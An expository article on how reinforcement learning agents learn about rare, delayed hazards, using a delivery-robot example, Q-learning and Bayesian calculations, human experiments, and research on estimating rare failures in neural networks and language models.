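# Rare, delayed danger in reinforcement learning: how agents learn about risks they have not yet encountered

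## How a reinforcement learner comes to know about danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions, without being shown the right answer. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Atari games, to control robots and to fine-tune language models.

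A reinforcement learner learns about harm only after harm occurs, unless someone gives it information from another source. If the harm is rare, the program may run well for a very long time, and its good record may mean that it is safe or only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

The program that learns is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the environment is in some state (for a delivery robot, its position and battery charge). The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A negative reward is a punishment, and it is how the agent learns that harm has occurred. The agent therefore learns nothing from harm that doesn't affect the reward. Many tasks consist of episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, such as one game or one delivery. The agent's policy is its rule for picking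 an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward on average.

Most agents give later rewards less weight in that total. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a punishment five steps away keeps 95 percent of its weight; with γ = 0.9, it keeps 59 percent.

Many agents compare actions using a value estimate, Q(s,a), which is the current guess of the total future reward that follows action a in state s. The designer has to choose a starting value for each estimate, before the agent has tried the action. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether it was wrong about the others. It therefore needs to explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best to learn what they do. The simplest method, ε-greedy,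 picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate.

### The two routes

Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly. Each trip is one episode, and at the start the robot chooses between two routes. The safe route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives a reward of 2, but on one trip in 1,000 its rough ground causes a fault that carries a penalty of 5,000. The fault shows only five steps later, when the robot has left the route and is doing something else.

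A penalty of 5,000 spread over 1,000 trips averages 5 per trip, so the short route's average reward is 2 − 5 = −3, which is 4 lower than the safe route's. But on 999 of every 1,000 trips, the short route gives twice the reward of the safe one.

If the fault instead strikes on one trip in 100,000 and nothing else changes, it reduces the average reward by 0.05 a trip, and the short route is worth 1.95. A robot that avoids the short route then gives up almost half of the reward it could earn.

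| Route | Chance of a fault | Average cost of faults per trip | Average worth of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 0 | 1 |
| Short | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | −3 |
| Short, variant | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 1.95 |

The two routes are equally good on average if a fault occurs once in 5,000 trips. Which route is better therefore depends on whether faults are more or less frequent than that, and the robot can hardly estimate this from a few hundred trips.

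These figures leave out discounting. A mild discount changes little, and with γ = 0.99 the short route is still worth about −2.75. With a steep discount of γ = 0.7, however, the punishment keeps only 17 percent of its weight and the short route is worth 1.16, so a robot would take it even if it knew the true fault rate exactly. Its choice would come from the designer's discount, which gives little weight to anything five steps away, rather than from ignorance of the danger.

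### One update, with numbers

Q-learning is one of the standard methods for improving value estimates, and the textbook Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, gives its rule in a single line. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it computes

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α is the fraction of this error added to the previous estimate.

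In this example, α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, and every estimate starts at 0. The robot takes the short route for the first time and receives 2. It has never received a reward on the rest of the trip, so the estimate for the next state is still 0. The error is 2 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 2, and the estimate for the short route rises from 0 to 0.2. On the second clean trip the error is 1.8 and the estimate rises to 0.38. After seven clean trips it is 1.04. The estimate for the safe route cannot exceed 1, so from then on the robot chooses the short route whenever it is not exploring. On average, the first fault is still about 1,000 trips away.

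When the fault occurs, the punishment of 5,000 arrives five steps after the robot chose its route, and the rule updates only the estimate for the action the robot took immediately before the punishment. If the robot was unloading parcels, the estimate for unloading falls from 0 to −500, and the estimate for the short route does not change on that trip.

A worked example in Murphy shows the same delay with a reward instead of a loss. An agent walks along a corridor of three cells and earns 1 for leaving at the far end, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After the first episode, only the last cell has a positive estimate, 1. After the second, the middle cell has an estimate of 0.9, and after the third, the first cell has 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads back one cell per episode. The effect of a loss from a fault must likewise spread back to the fork between the routes over later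 trips.

Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values if the agent keeps them in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and shrinks its learning rate in the proper way. To meet the second condition, the robot would have to keep trying the short route forever, and so would keep having faults. Larger agents replace the table with a neural network, which lets them handle far more states but weakens the guarantee.

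### Rare, late and without a trace

Rarity, delay and the absence of any earlier sign each make a danger harder to learn about in a different way. When a danger is rare, the average the agent needs to estimate depends on an event that most samples leave out. Delay causes the agent to attribute the punishment to the wrong action at first.

The hardest of these problems to overcome is that a danger leaves no trace before it first occurs. A robot that faces one fault in 1,000 trips and another that faces one in 100,000 can have exactly the same history of states, actions and rewards until the first fault. A learning rule that uses only that history must give both robots the same estimates, and so the same behaviour, although one ought to stop and the other ought to carry on. Refining the update rule cannot separate the two cases, so the learner needs something from outside its history, whether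 an assumption, a warning or advice.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated car can drive straight through a pass in 91 steps or go around it in 136. Every path through the pass crosses a belt of dangerous cells, each with a 1.2 percent chance of a crash, so the direct route ends in a crash about 13.5 percent of the time. The agents had to estimate this danger from a limited number of observations. One agent treated the observed crash frequency as the true probability and aimed for the highest average return, and it always drove through the pass. That choice is defensible because the direct route has a slightly higher average return, 169.4 against 164.

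The second agent also treated the observed crash frequency as the true one, but it was risk-averse, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, and with good data it preferred the detour. With up to 67 observations of the hazard, it drove through the belt. With 90, it still did so in 73 percent of runs, and it stayed out only with 167 or more. Its risk aversion did not help while its data contained too few bad outcomes: at a crash rate of 1.2 percent, 67 observations contain on average less than one crash, and 167 contain two. The agent that stayed safe throughout used a set of crash probabilities consistent with the observations, rather than only the most likely one.

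The car's shortcut is more like the variant of the two routes than the original, because it has the higher average return and the only reason to reject it is a dislike of crashes. In the original, the short route has the lower average return, so an agent that knows the fault rate can reject it without any special attitude to risk.

### Hazards, catastrophes and traps

A hazard is an unlikely event that causes a large loss and that some action can trigger. The robot's fault is a milder hazard because the robot can recover the loss with 5,000 trips on the safe route. An agent can learn about hazards like this by trial and error, but it takes large losses in the process.

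A catastrophe is harm that no later success can make up for. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the example of a self-driving car that cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. The essay *learning with catastrophes* instead defines a catastrophe as any event that people would not accept even once. The two definitions mostly cover the same events, but the second is easier to apply because a designer can write down what must never happen without first working out whether anything could make up for it.

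A trap is a state of low reward from which the agent can never return. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever. Another environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, and no algorithm can do well in both. In at least one of them, the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best behaviour from the start, grows in proportion to time.

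Traps and catastrophes overlap, but they are different. A car that kills someone has caused a catastrophe, but it has not entered a trap if it can still drive and collect rewards as before. A robot permanently wedged behind a cabinet is in a trap, which may or may not count as a catastrophe, depending on the robot.

Whether ordinary exploration is acceptable depends on whether the agent can recover from the harm. Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the safe route is better and explores with ε = 0.1. Half of its random choices are the short route, so it still takes that route on one trip in 20. If the robot can recover from a fault, this exploration reduces its average reward by 0.2 per trip, which a designer might well accept. If a fault destroys the robot, the same setting means it will last about 20,000 trips on average. More generally, Kosoy notes that algorithms that keep exploring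 at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Liaw and Plaut find that nearly all of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, either because rewards have a lower limit, because the environment resets after each episode, or because the agent can get from any state to any other. The environment does reset in a simulator, but often not for a physical robot, where starting a new episode in the training code does not return the floor, the parcels and the people nearby to their earlier state. Without such assumptions, according to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs outside guidance. One source of guidance is a mentor, a person or system that the agent can ask for advice or ask to act for it, instead of choosing for itself.

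### The 2016 statement, and the work in order

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the problem its best-known formulation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists "safe exploration" among five practical research problems about accidents. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They observed that common exploration methods either choose actions at random or rate untried actions optimistically, and do nothing to avoid danger. Engineers at the time often hard-coded a safeguard, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this would work only where few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them beforehand.

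Later work has made the goal more exact. *SHAPO* (2026) requires an agent to keep its total cost low during learning while still reaching a high reward, and to avoid policies whose cost is low on average but occasionally enormous. Liaw and Plaut still describe learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them as the fundamental obstacle.

Training the delivery robot, or judging one that is already trained, involves different work before and after the first fault. Before it, the first task is to work out how much can be inferred from a clean record. The next is to choose the initial value estimates, which determine how the robot treats a route it has never tried. Irreversible harm requires protection that does not depend on learning from experience, and the remaining hazards require searching for warnings before the robot encounters the hazards themselves. After a fault, the robot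 has to connect it with a choice made five steps earlier and give it the right weight against hundreds of good trips. Its trainer then has to check that one bad trip has not driven it off a short route worth 1.95, and that it does not forget the fault during the long period without faults that follows.

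## Working out what a clean record shows

Suppose the delivery robot has taken the short route 1,000 times without a fault. If every trip has the same fault probability p, and no trip affects another, the probability of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)^n. On the original short route, where p is 1 in 1,000, a robot has a 37 percent chance of a clean record after 1,000 trips and a 5 percent chance after 3,000, even though the route is worth −3 a trip on average.

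On the variant, with one fault per 100,000 trips, the probability of 1,000 clean trips is 99 percent. The clean record is therefore only 2.7 times as likely on the good short route as on the bad one, which is weak evidence when the penalty for a mistake is 5,000.

### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper limit on the fault rate. Take the value of p at which n clean trips would have only a 5 percent chance:

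(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of a record this clean would be less than 5 percent.

After 1,000 clean trips the limit is 1 in 333, so the robot can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. It needs 3,000 clean trips to lower the limit to that rate. That is still too few to decide between the two routes, which break even at one fault in 5,000 trips. The robot needs 15,000 clean trips to lower the limit to the break-even rate.

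Only trips on the short route provide evidence about how dangerous it is. A robot that takes the short route on 5 percent of its trips, and the safe route on the rest, needs 20,000 trips to collect 1,000 useful ones and 300,000 to collect 15,000. Anyone judging a trained agent should therefore check how often it took each action, because the total length of its record can be misleading.

Because the danger is delayed, a trip counts as clean only if someone watched the five steps after the robot chose its route. If the log stops earlier, every trip looks clean, however high the fault rate is. The formula also assumes that future trips resemble past ones, so 3,000 clean trips in summer are weak evidence that the robot is safe on ice.

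### The Bayesian calculation

To compare the routes, the robot needs a single figure for the fault rate as well as a limit on it. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible fault rate before the first trip. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that this rate would have produced the record. With a uniform prior, all rates between 0 and 1 start with equal weight, so after n clean trips the weight of rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The expected fault rate, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

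∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

The short route's expected worth is then 2 − 5,000/(n + 2), which reaches the safe route's 1 after 4,998 clean trips.

| Clean trips on the short route | Chance of this record at 1 fault in 1,000 | 95% upper limit on the fault rate | Expected fault rate, uniform prior | Expected worth of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
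| 100 | 90% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 102 | −47 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 333 | 1 in 1,002 | −2.99 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,002 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 1,667 | 1 in 5,002 | 1.00 |
| 15,000 | under 0.0001% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 15,002 | 1.67 |

The Q-learning robot in the previous section preferred the short route after seven clean trips. The Bayesian agent waits for about 5,000 because its calculation includes a loss that it has never received. Even then, it assigns a 37 percent probability to fault rates above 1 in 5,000, so a cautious designer might make it wait longer.

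The answer depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior has the same effect as two imaginary trips, one with a fault, and gives the untried short route an expected value of −2,498. An engineer who trusts records from another fleet might instead give the robot 100,000 imaginary trips with one fault, and the robot would then take the short route from the start. If those records came from smoother ground and the true rate here is 1 in 1,000, the robot needs about 24 faults, with a total penalty of 120,000, before its expected fault rate rises above the break-even point. A prior that gives faults zero probability is worse still, because no evidence can change it.

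All of this works only if the agent already knows that a cost of 5,000 is possible. A clean record puts a probable upper limit on how often a fault happens, but it doesn't show how bad one would be, so someone has to give the agent a figure for the possible loss, C. The short route gains only 1 per trip over the safe one, so under the uniform prior the agent needs about C clean trips before the short route is worth taking. A possible loss of a million requires about a million clean trips, and for a catastrophe no record is long enough.

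### Why most learners guess too low

Now suppose that 100 robots each take the original short route 200 times, and each estimates the fault rate by dividing its own faults by its own trips. About 82 have no faults and estimate the rate at zero. Another 16 have one fault and estimate it at 1 in 200, which is five times too high, and the remaining two have more. The 100 estimates average 1 in 1,000, which is the correct rate, but about four in five robots underestimate the danger.

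The cause is the skewed distribution of rare events in small samples, not an arithmetic error by any robot. Pooling the records helps a great deal, since the fleet has 20,000 trips and about 20 faults. Robots that learn separately can't use this information. If one of them drops a good option after an early fault, it may never correct its estimate, which is known as the hot stove effect.

People who learn from their own experience show a similar pattern. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choose between two options with money at stake. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked, drawing one outcome each time, before choosing an option for a real payment.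 Each student worked on three of six such problems.

In one of the problems, which resembles the two routes, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was the choice of 64 percent of those who read the description and 28 percent of those who learned by sampling. All 12 samplers who had drawn the large loss less often than its probability implied chose the gamble, but only six of the 13 who had drawn it at least as often as expected did.

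Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. The samplers stopped after a median of 15 draws, about seven per button, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than expected. They also relied more on recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 percent. A rare event is usually absent from the most recent draws, so relying on them reduces its influence even in a long record. The rare events in these problems had probabilities of up to 20 percent, and a fault on one trip in 1,000 would be far easier to miss.

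A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate also gives recent experience the most weight. With α = 0.1, the last 20 updates carry 88 percent of the weight. The robot's estimate for the short route is practically the same after 100 clean trips as after 10,000, so the estimate alone does not show how much evidence supports it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the human effect comes from small samples alone. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and attributed the effect almost entirely to sampling error, meaning that people judge accurately what they have seen but have seen too little. Most of the samplers' choices contradicted prospect theory, a standard model in which people give small probabilities too much weight, when Fox and Hadar used the true probabilities, but agreed with it when they used the frequencies each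 student had seen. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely followed the observed frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97.

Later work supports part of this explanation. The evidence now includes a meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues covering 4,400 people and 45,239 decisions, which *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty* draws on. But *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* cites many studies in which the difference remained after researchers excluded sampling error, and *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* cites a meta-analysis with the same result. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) consider it established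 that some such gap exists, but unclear what causes it.

A more recent experiment gave people more information by showing them the results of both options after every choice. In *When jackpot misleads*, He, Rich and colleagues (2025) had 32 people make 50 choices in each of 14 blocks, where some options paid a large reward 10 percent of the time and otherwise nothing. Participants chose these jackpot options less than half the time, and about equally often whether they were the better or the worse choice. Underweighting the jackpot can't fully explain this. It should have made a poor jackpot option easier to reject, but participants made more mistakes when one was present. The reinforcement learning model that fitted best included a fixed bias about the jackpot options, independent of their learned value. The rare events in this study were gains, so the result may not carry over to rare losses.

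### Estimating a rare failure without waiting for it

Some dangers come from the agent's own behaviour, as when a neural network gives a harmful output on a few unusual inputs. An evaluator can run such a network many times before anyone uses it, but a clean record still can't rule out failures too rare to appear in those runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Phi-4 gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.0 percent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 27.1 percent of the requests had received at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6 to 74.0 percent. An automated judge classified the answers, and with so many answers per request, even a very low error rate would produce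 some false alarms.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a simulator produces faults on one trip in 10 instead of one in 1,000. If its operator counts each fault as one hundredth of a fault, 1,000 simulated trips give a good estimate of the true rate. Angell and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

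This still requires someone to produce the failure, and an evaluator who never does gets an estimate of zero. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed calculating the probability from the network's internal workings instead. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features of a network are active at once, where each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, an evaluator can calculate the probability of a catastrophe as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, without finding an input that causes one.

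The same reasoning could work for the robot. Suppose a fault needs wet ground, a heavy load and a worn wheel, and each occurs on one trip in 10. A few hundred clean trips are enough to estimate those three rates, and multiplying them gives an estimated fault rate of 1 in 1,000. But if customers order heavier goods on wet days, the true rate is higher.

For a whole network, the proposal is to start with a description of the likely inputs and work out, layer by layer, an approximate distribution of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The distribution at the last layer then gives the probability of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center described a serious flaw in this method. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but if the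 method doesn't record how the first answer was computed, it treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates the chance of agreement at 50 percent.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token, or piece of text, for tokens whose true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, and used over four billion runs to find the true values. Their main internal method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. Its estimates were better than those from plain sampling but worse than those from importance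 sampling.

That ranking depended partly on the scoring. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a score that can handle zeros. The importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest outputs because they had found no input that produced them. The internal method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

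Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches the rare event through a series of intermediate levels, each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies the probabilities. It was less biased, and it scored best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older internal method scored best because it tends to overestimate. For the delivery robot, an overestimate is usually the less harmful mistake.

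The clearest success so far is on much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. Their method tracks the mean, spread and some higher-order statistics of the activations through the layers, without running any inputs. They compared it with sampling 5,695 random inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation. Sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability being estimated is below 1 in 5,695. The new method kept its relative error under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower.

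Wu and colleagues hope to train networks on such estimates, so that a network could learn to avoid a danger that never occurred in training. So far they have trained a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than using the ordinary method. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the estimation method relies on random weights, because training can make important some statistics that the method does not track. Parulekar and Liu used trained networks, but none with more than four layers.

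These calculations also need a description of the inputs the agent will receive. For the delivery robot, that means a model of the ground. If the model leaves out the rough patch on the short route, the estimated risk will be too low, however accurately the method analyses the network.

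## Choosing the initial value estimates

The Bayesian robot in the previous section started with a prior over fault rates. A Q-learning robot does not estimate the fault rate, and its only guess about a route it has never taken is the initial value estimate. That estimate is optimistic if it is above the route's true value and pessimistic if it is below. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so the initial estimate determines whether it ever tries a route, and therefore whether it ever encounters the hazard there.

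### The two routes from different starts

Suppose the delivery robot is greedy, α is 0.1, and both routes start with the same estimate. The reward is 1 for the safe route and 2 for the short one. The estimates for the rest of the trip start at 0, so each clean trip moves the chosen route's estimate a tenth of the way towards that route's reward.

If both routes start at +10, the safe route's estimate after n trips is 1 + 9 × 0.9^n, and the short route's estimate after m trips without a fault is 2 + 8 × 0.9^m. Each of these trips yields less than the robot's estimate, so the estimate falls and the robot soon switches to the other route. The switching stops when the safe route's estimate drops below 2, because the short route's estimate stays above 2 until a fault occurs. This takes 21 trips on the safe route, the last at around trip 64 overall. The robot then takes the short route every time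 until a fault.

If both routes' estimates start at −10, they are tied, so the robot picks its first route at random. If it picks the safe route, that estimate rises to −8.9 while the estimate for the short route stays at −10, so the robot keeps taking the safe route forever. If it picks the short route first, that estimate rises to −8.8, and the robot keeps taking it until a fault occurs.

| Start for both routes | Behaviour before any fault | Average worth per trip at 1 fault in 1,000 | Average worth per trip at 1 fault in 100,000 |
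|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 21 safe trips, then only the short route | −3 | 1.95 |
| +2 | 1 safe trip, then only the short route | −3 | 1.95 |
| 0 or −10 | Keeps whichever route it took first | −1 | 1.475 |

The last two columns show the worth of the route the robot settles on. In the bottom row, they are averages over many robots, half of which settle on each route.

In every row, the robot behaves the same way at both fault rates. Optimistic initial estimates lead all the robots to the short route, which is the right choice in the variant and the wrong one in the original. With pessimistic estimates, the route depends on chance, and half of the robots never try the short one. That is the only reason pessimism does better in the original, and in the variant those robots do worse.

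Random exploration gradually undoes the effect of a low initial estimate. With ε = 0.1, a robot that began on the safe route takes the short one about once every 20 trips. If the short route's estimate starts at −10, the robot needs 24 fault-free trips on that route to raise it past 1, so it switches after about 480 trips in all. If the estimate starts at 0, the robot needs seven and switches after about 140. The lower estimate therefore delays the switch by about 340 trips. But the first fault takes an average of 1,000 trips on the short route to occur, so the robot will usually have switched before it has any evidence of danger.

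### Why zero is not a neutral start

Designers often start every estimate at 0, and neural networks usually start with outputs near 0 too. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* that this is pessimistic when rewards are never negative, because 0 is then the lowest total an agent can receive. In their example, one action is worth 0.1 and the other is worth 1. A greedy agent that starts both estimates at 0 picks an action at random, raises its estimate for that action, and repeats it forever, so it learns the better action only if it picks that one first.

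An initial estimate of zero becomes optimistic when everyday rewards are negative. Suppose an engineer changes only the scoring, so that the robot gets −2 for a trip on the safe route and −1 for a trip on the short route without an accident. The short route is still better by 1, but 0 is now higher than any reward on either route. Each trip lowers the estimate for the route taken, so the robot tries both routes, whereas under the old scoring it would have kept to its first. It settles on the short route after seven trips on the safe one.

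Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that if every estimate starts at Q₀, the first experience of an action moves its estimate towards r + γQ₀. This raises the estimate if r is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it if r is smaller. An initial value of zero is therefore neutral only where an ordinary step earns zero reward.

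The starting value can matter greatly even when the agent has excellent guidance. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid and added hints to its rewards, so that the best actions earned exactly 0 and all others earned less. The agent quickly learned a good path when its initial estimates were 0, but it still had not learned one after 100,000 training steps when they were −1 or +1.

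### Shifting every reward by a constant

Switching from rewards to costs subtracted 3 from the reward of each trip, and this had the same effect on the robot's choices as raising both starts by 3. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, studied the general case. Adding a constant b to every reward raises every true value by

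b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

If the value estimates start at 0, adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to starting them at −b/(1 − γ) with the original rewards. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.1 from every reward is equivalent to starting at +10, which makes the agent explore. Adding 0.1 is equivalent to starting at −10, which makes it keep to actions it has already tried.

For an agent with a table of estimates, the equivalence follows from the update rule. Suppose each estimate of the agent with shifted rewards is b/(1 − γ) higher than the other agent's. Its temporal-difference error then contains an extra b from the reward, an extra γb/(1 − γ) from the next state and an extra −b/(1 − γ) from the old estimate. These add up to zero, so the two agents make identical updates. They also make identical choices if their rule for choosing depends only on the differences between estimates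 in a state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists greedy and ε-greedy choice among the rules that meet this condition.

The infinite sum applies only if the task never ends. If an episode ends after T steps, the shift adds only T terms, so long episodes gain or lose more than short ones. Suppose a trip takes 15 steps by the safe route and 10 by the short one, and an engineer subtracts 1 from the reward at every step to encourage exploration. Without discounting, the value of the safe route falls from 1 to −14, and that of the short route falls from −3 to −13. The robot will now prefer the short route even if it knows the fault rate exactly. A positive shift rewards the robot for taking longer.

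Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues left out this condition. The standard remedy, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also gives, amounts to shifting the last reward of each episode by b/(1 − γ) instead of b. This is the total the shift would have added if the episode had continued forever, so every episode's value changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

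### Why learning theory favours optimism

An agent that overestimates an action's value tries the action because the estimate is high, receives less than expected, and lowers the estimate. It may never correct an underestimate, because it has no reason to try the action and so collects no evidence about it.

*The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) reviews the methods built on this asymmetry. With sufficiently high initial estimates, Q-learning converges to a nearly optimal solution, whereas ε-greedy exploration can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states. The R-max algorithm instead puts the optimism into a model of the environment, in which every action the agent has not yet tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best plan according to this model. Either that plan is also nearly the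 best one in the real environment, or it takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where the agent learns something. The second case can't continue indefinitely, because the number of unfamiliar actions is limited.

Szita and Lőrincz proved that their variant, which updates its model after every step, finds a nearly optimal policy in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They also tested it in a 50-by-50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner, rewards of 500 in two other corners and a punishment of 10 in many cells. Their optimistic agent found the best goal in all 20 runs. An ε-greedy agent found it in no runs with ε = 0.2 and in four with ε = 0.4.

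A designer needs to know very little to choose an optimistic start. The highest possible value is R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward for one step, and *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) notes that R_max is enough, without a map of the environment or the location of the goal. Starting above this maximum wastes time. An earlier algorithm started its estimates at twice the highest total that its environment allowed, and *ReversedQ* (2026) reports that halving them had a big effect on learning speed. Similarly, the delivery robot makes 21 safe trips when its estimate starts at +10, but only one when it starts at +2.

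The ceiling depends on the best reward, not the worst, so it is the same whether the penalty for a fault is 5,000 or five million.

An alternative to a high start is a bonus that shrinks with experience. Rashid and colleagues let the agent compare actions by

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, C is the bonus for an untried action, and M sets how fast the bonus fades. Suppose the robot's value estimates start at 0, with C = 10 and M = 2, and it takes the safe route first. That route's estimate becomes 0.1 and its bonus falls to 10/4 = 2.5, for a total of 2.6. The short route still has its full bonus of 10, so the robot takes it next. After nine trips on a route, its bonus is 0.1.

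For tasks with a fixed number of steps per episode, Rashid and colleagues proved that when M is at least 1, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A version of the algorithm that ignored the bonus when choosing actions could lose a constant amount per step forever, even on simple problems.

These guarantees are of little use for rare hazards because they assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The delivery robot's rewards span a range of about 5,000, so its bound is about 5,000 times larger and allows many faults while the robot learns. The guarantees also assume that the agent can recover from every loss, but full exploration eventually destroys an agent that can suffer permanent harm.

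### Why a neural network does not keep its starting values

A table stores each estimate separately, so an untried action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so an update for one action also changes the estimates for others. Rashid and colleagues demonstrated this with ten small networks initialized to output values around 3. After training on a handful of data points, the networks no longer gave 3 for inputs far from those points, and their outputs there differed widely from one another.

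For the same reason, a pessimistic initial estimate does not reliably keep an agent from trying a new action. If a robot's network has learned that 50 routes are worth 2 each, its estimate for a new route that looks similar will probably also be close to 2, even if the designer started that estimate at −10.

The count bonus avoids this problem because the agent calculates it outside the network. Of the agents Rashid and colleagues compared in a maze with a single reward, only theirs found the goal. Raising the network's initial output or subtracting a constant from the rewards made very little difference there, although raising the output helped on a simpler task.

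Sun and colleagues had more success with the subtraction, which improved a standard deep Q-network (a Q-learner that uses a neural network) on navigation tasks in small grids and on a task where a simulated car must climb a hill. They assume that the network's output stays near its starting value for very unfamiliar inputs, and they call this assumption mild. The ten networks show that it can fail, so the effect of a shift probably depends on how far the network generalises from the inputs it was trained on.

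More recent work tries to restore control over what a network predicts for unfamiliar actions. In one common method, the designer adds a fixed random function to a trainable network. The network learns to cancel the random function where there are data, and whatever remains elsewhere is used to measure uncertainty. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual random functions are too close to straight lines. A network that cancels such a function at a few points also cancels it in the gaps between them, so the measured uncertainty disappears there even though there are no data. The paper instead used sums of random waves whose wavelength the designer sets, and the measured uncertainty then grew with distance from the data. The resulting agent reached more new states and earned more reward than the strong exploration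 methods it was compared with.

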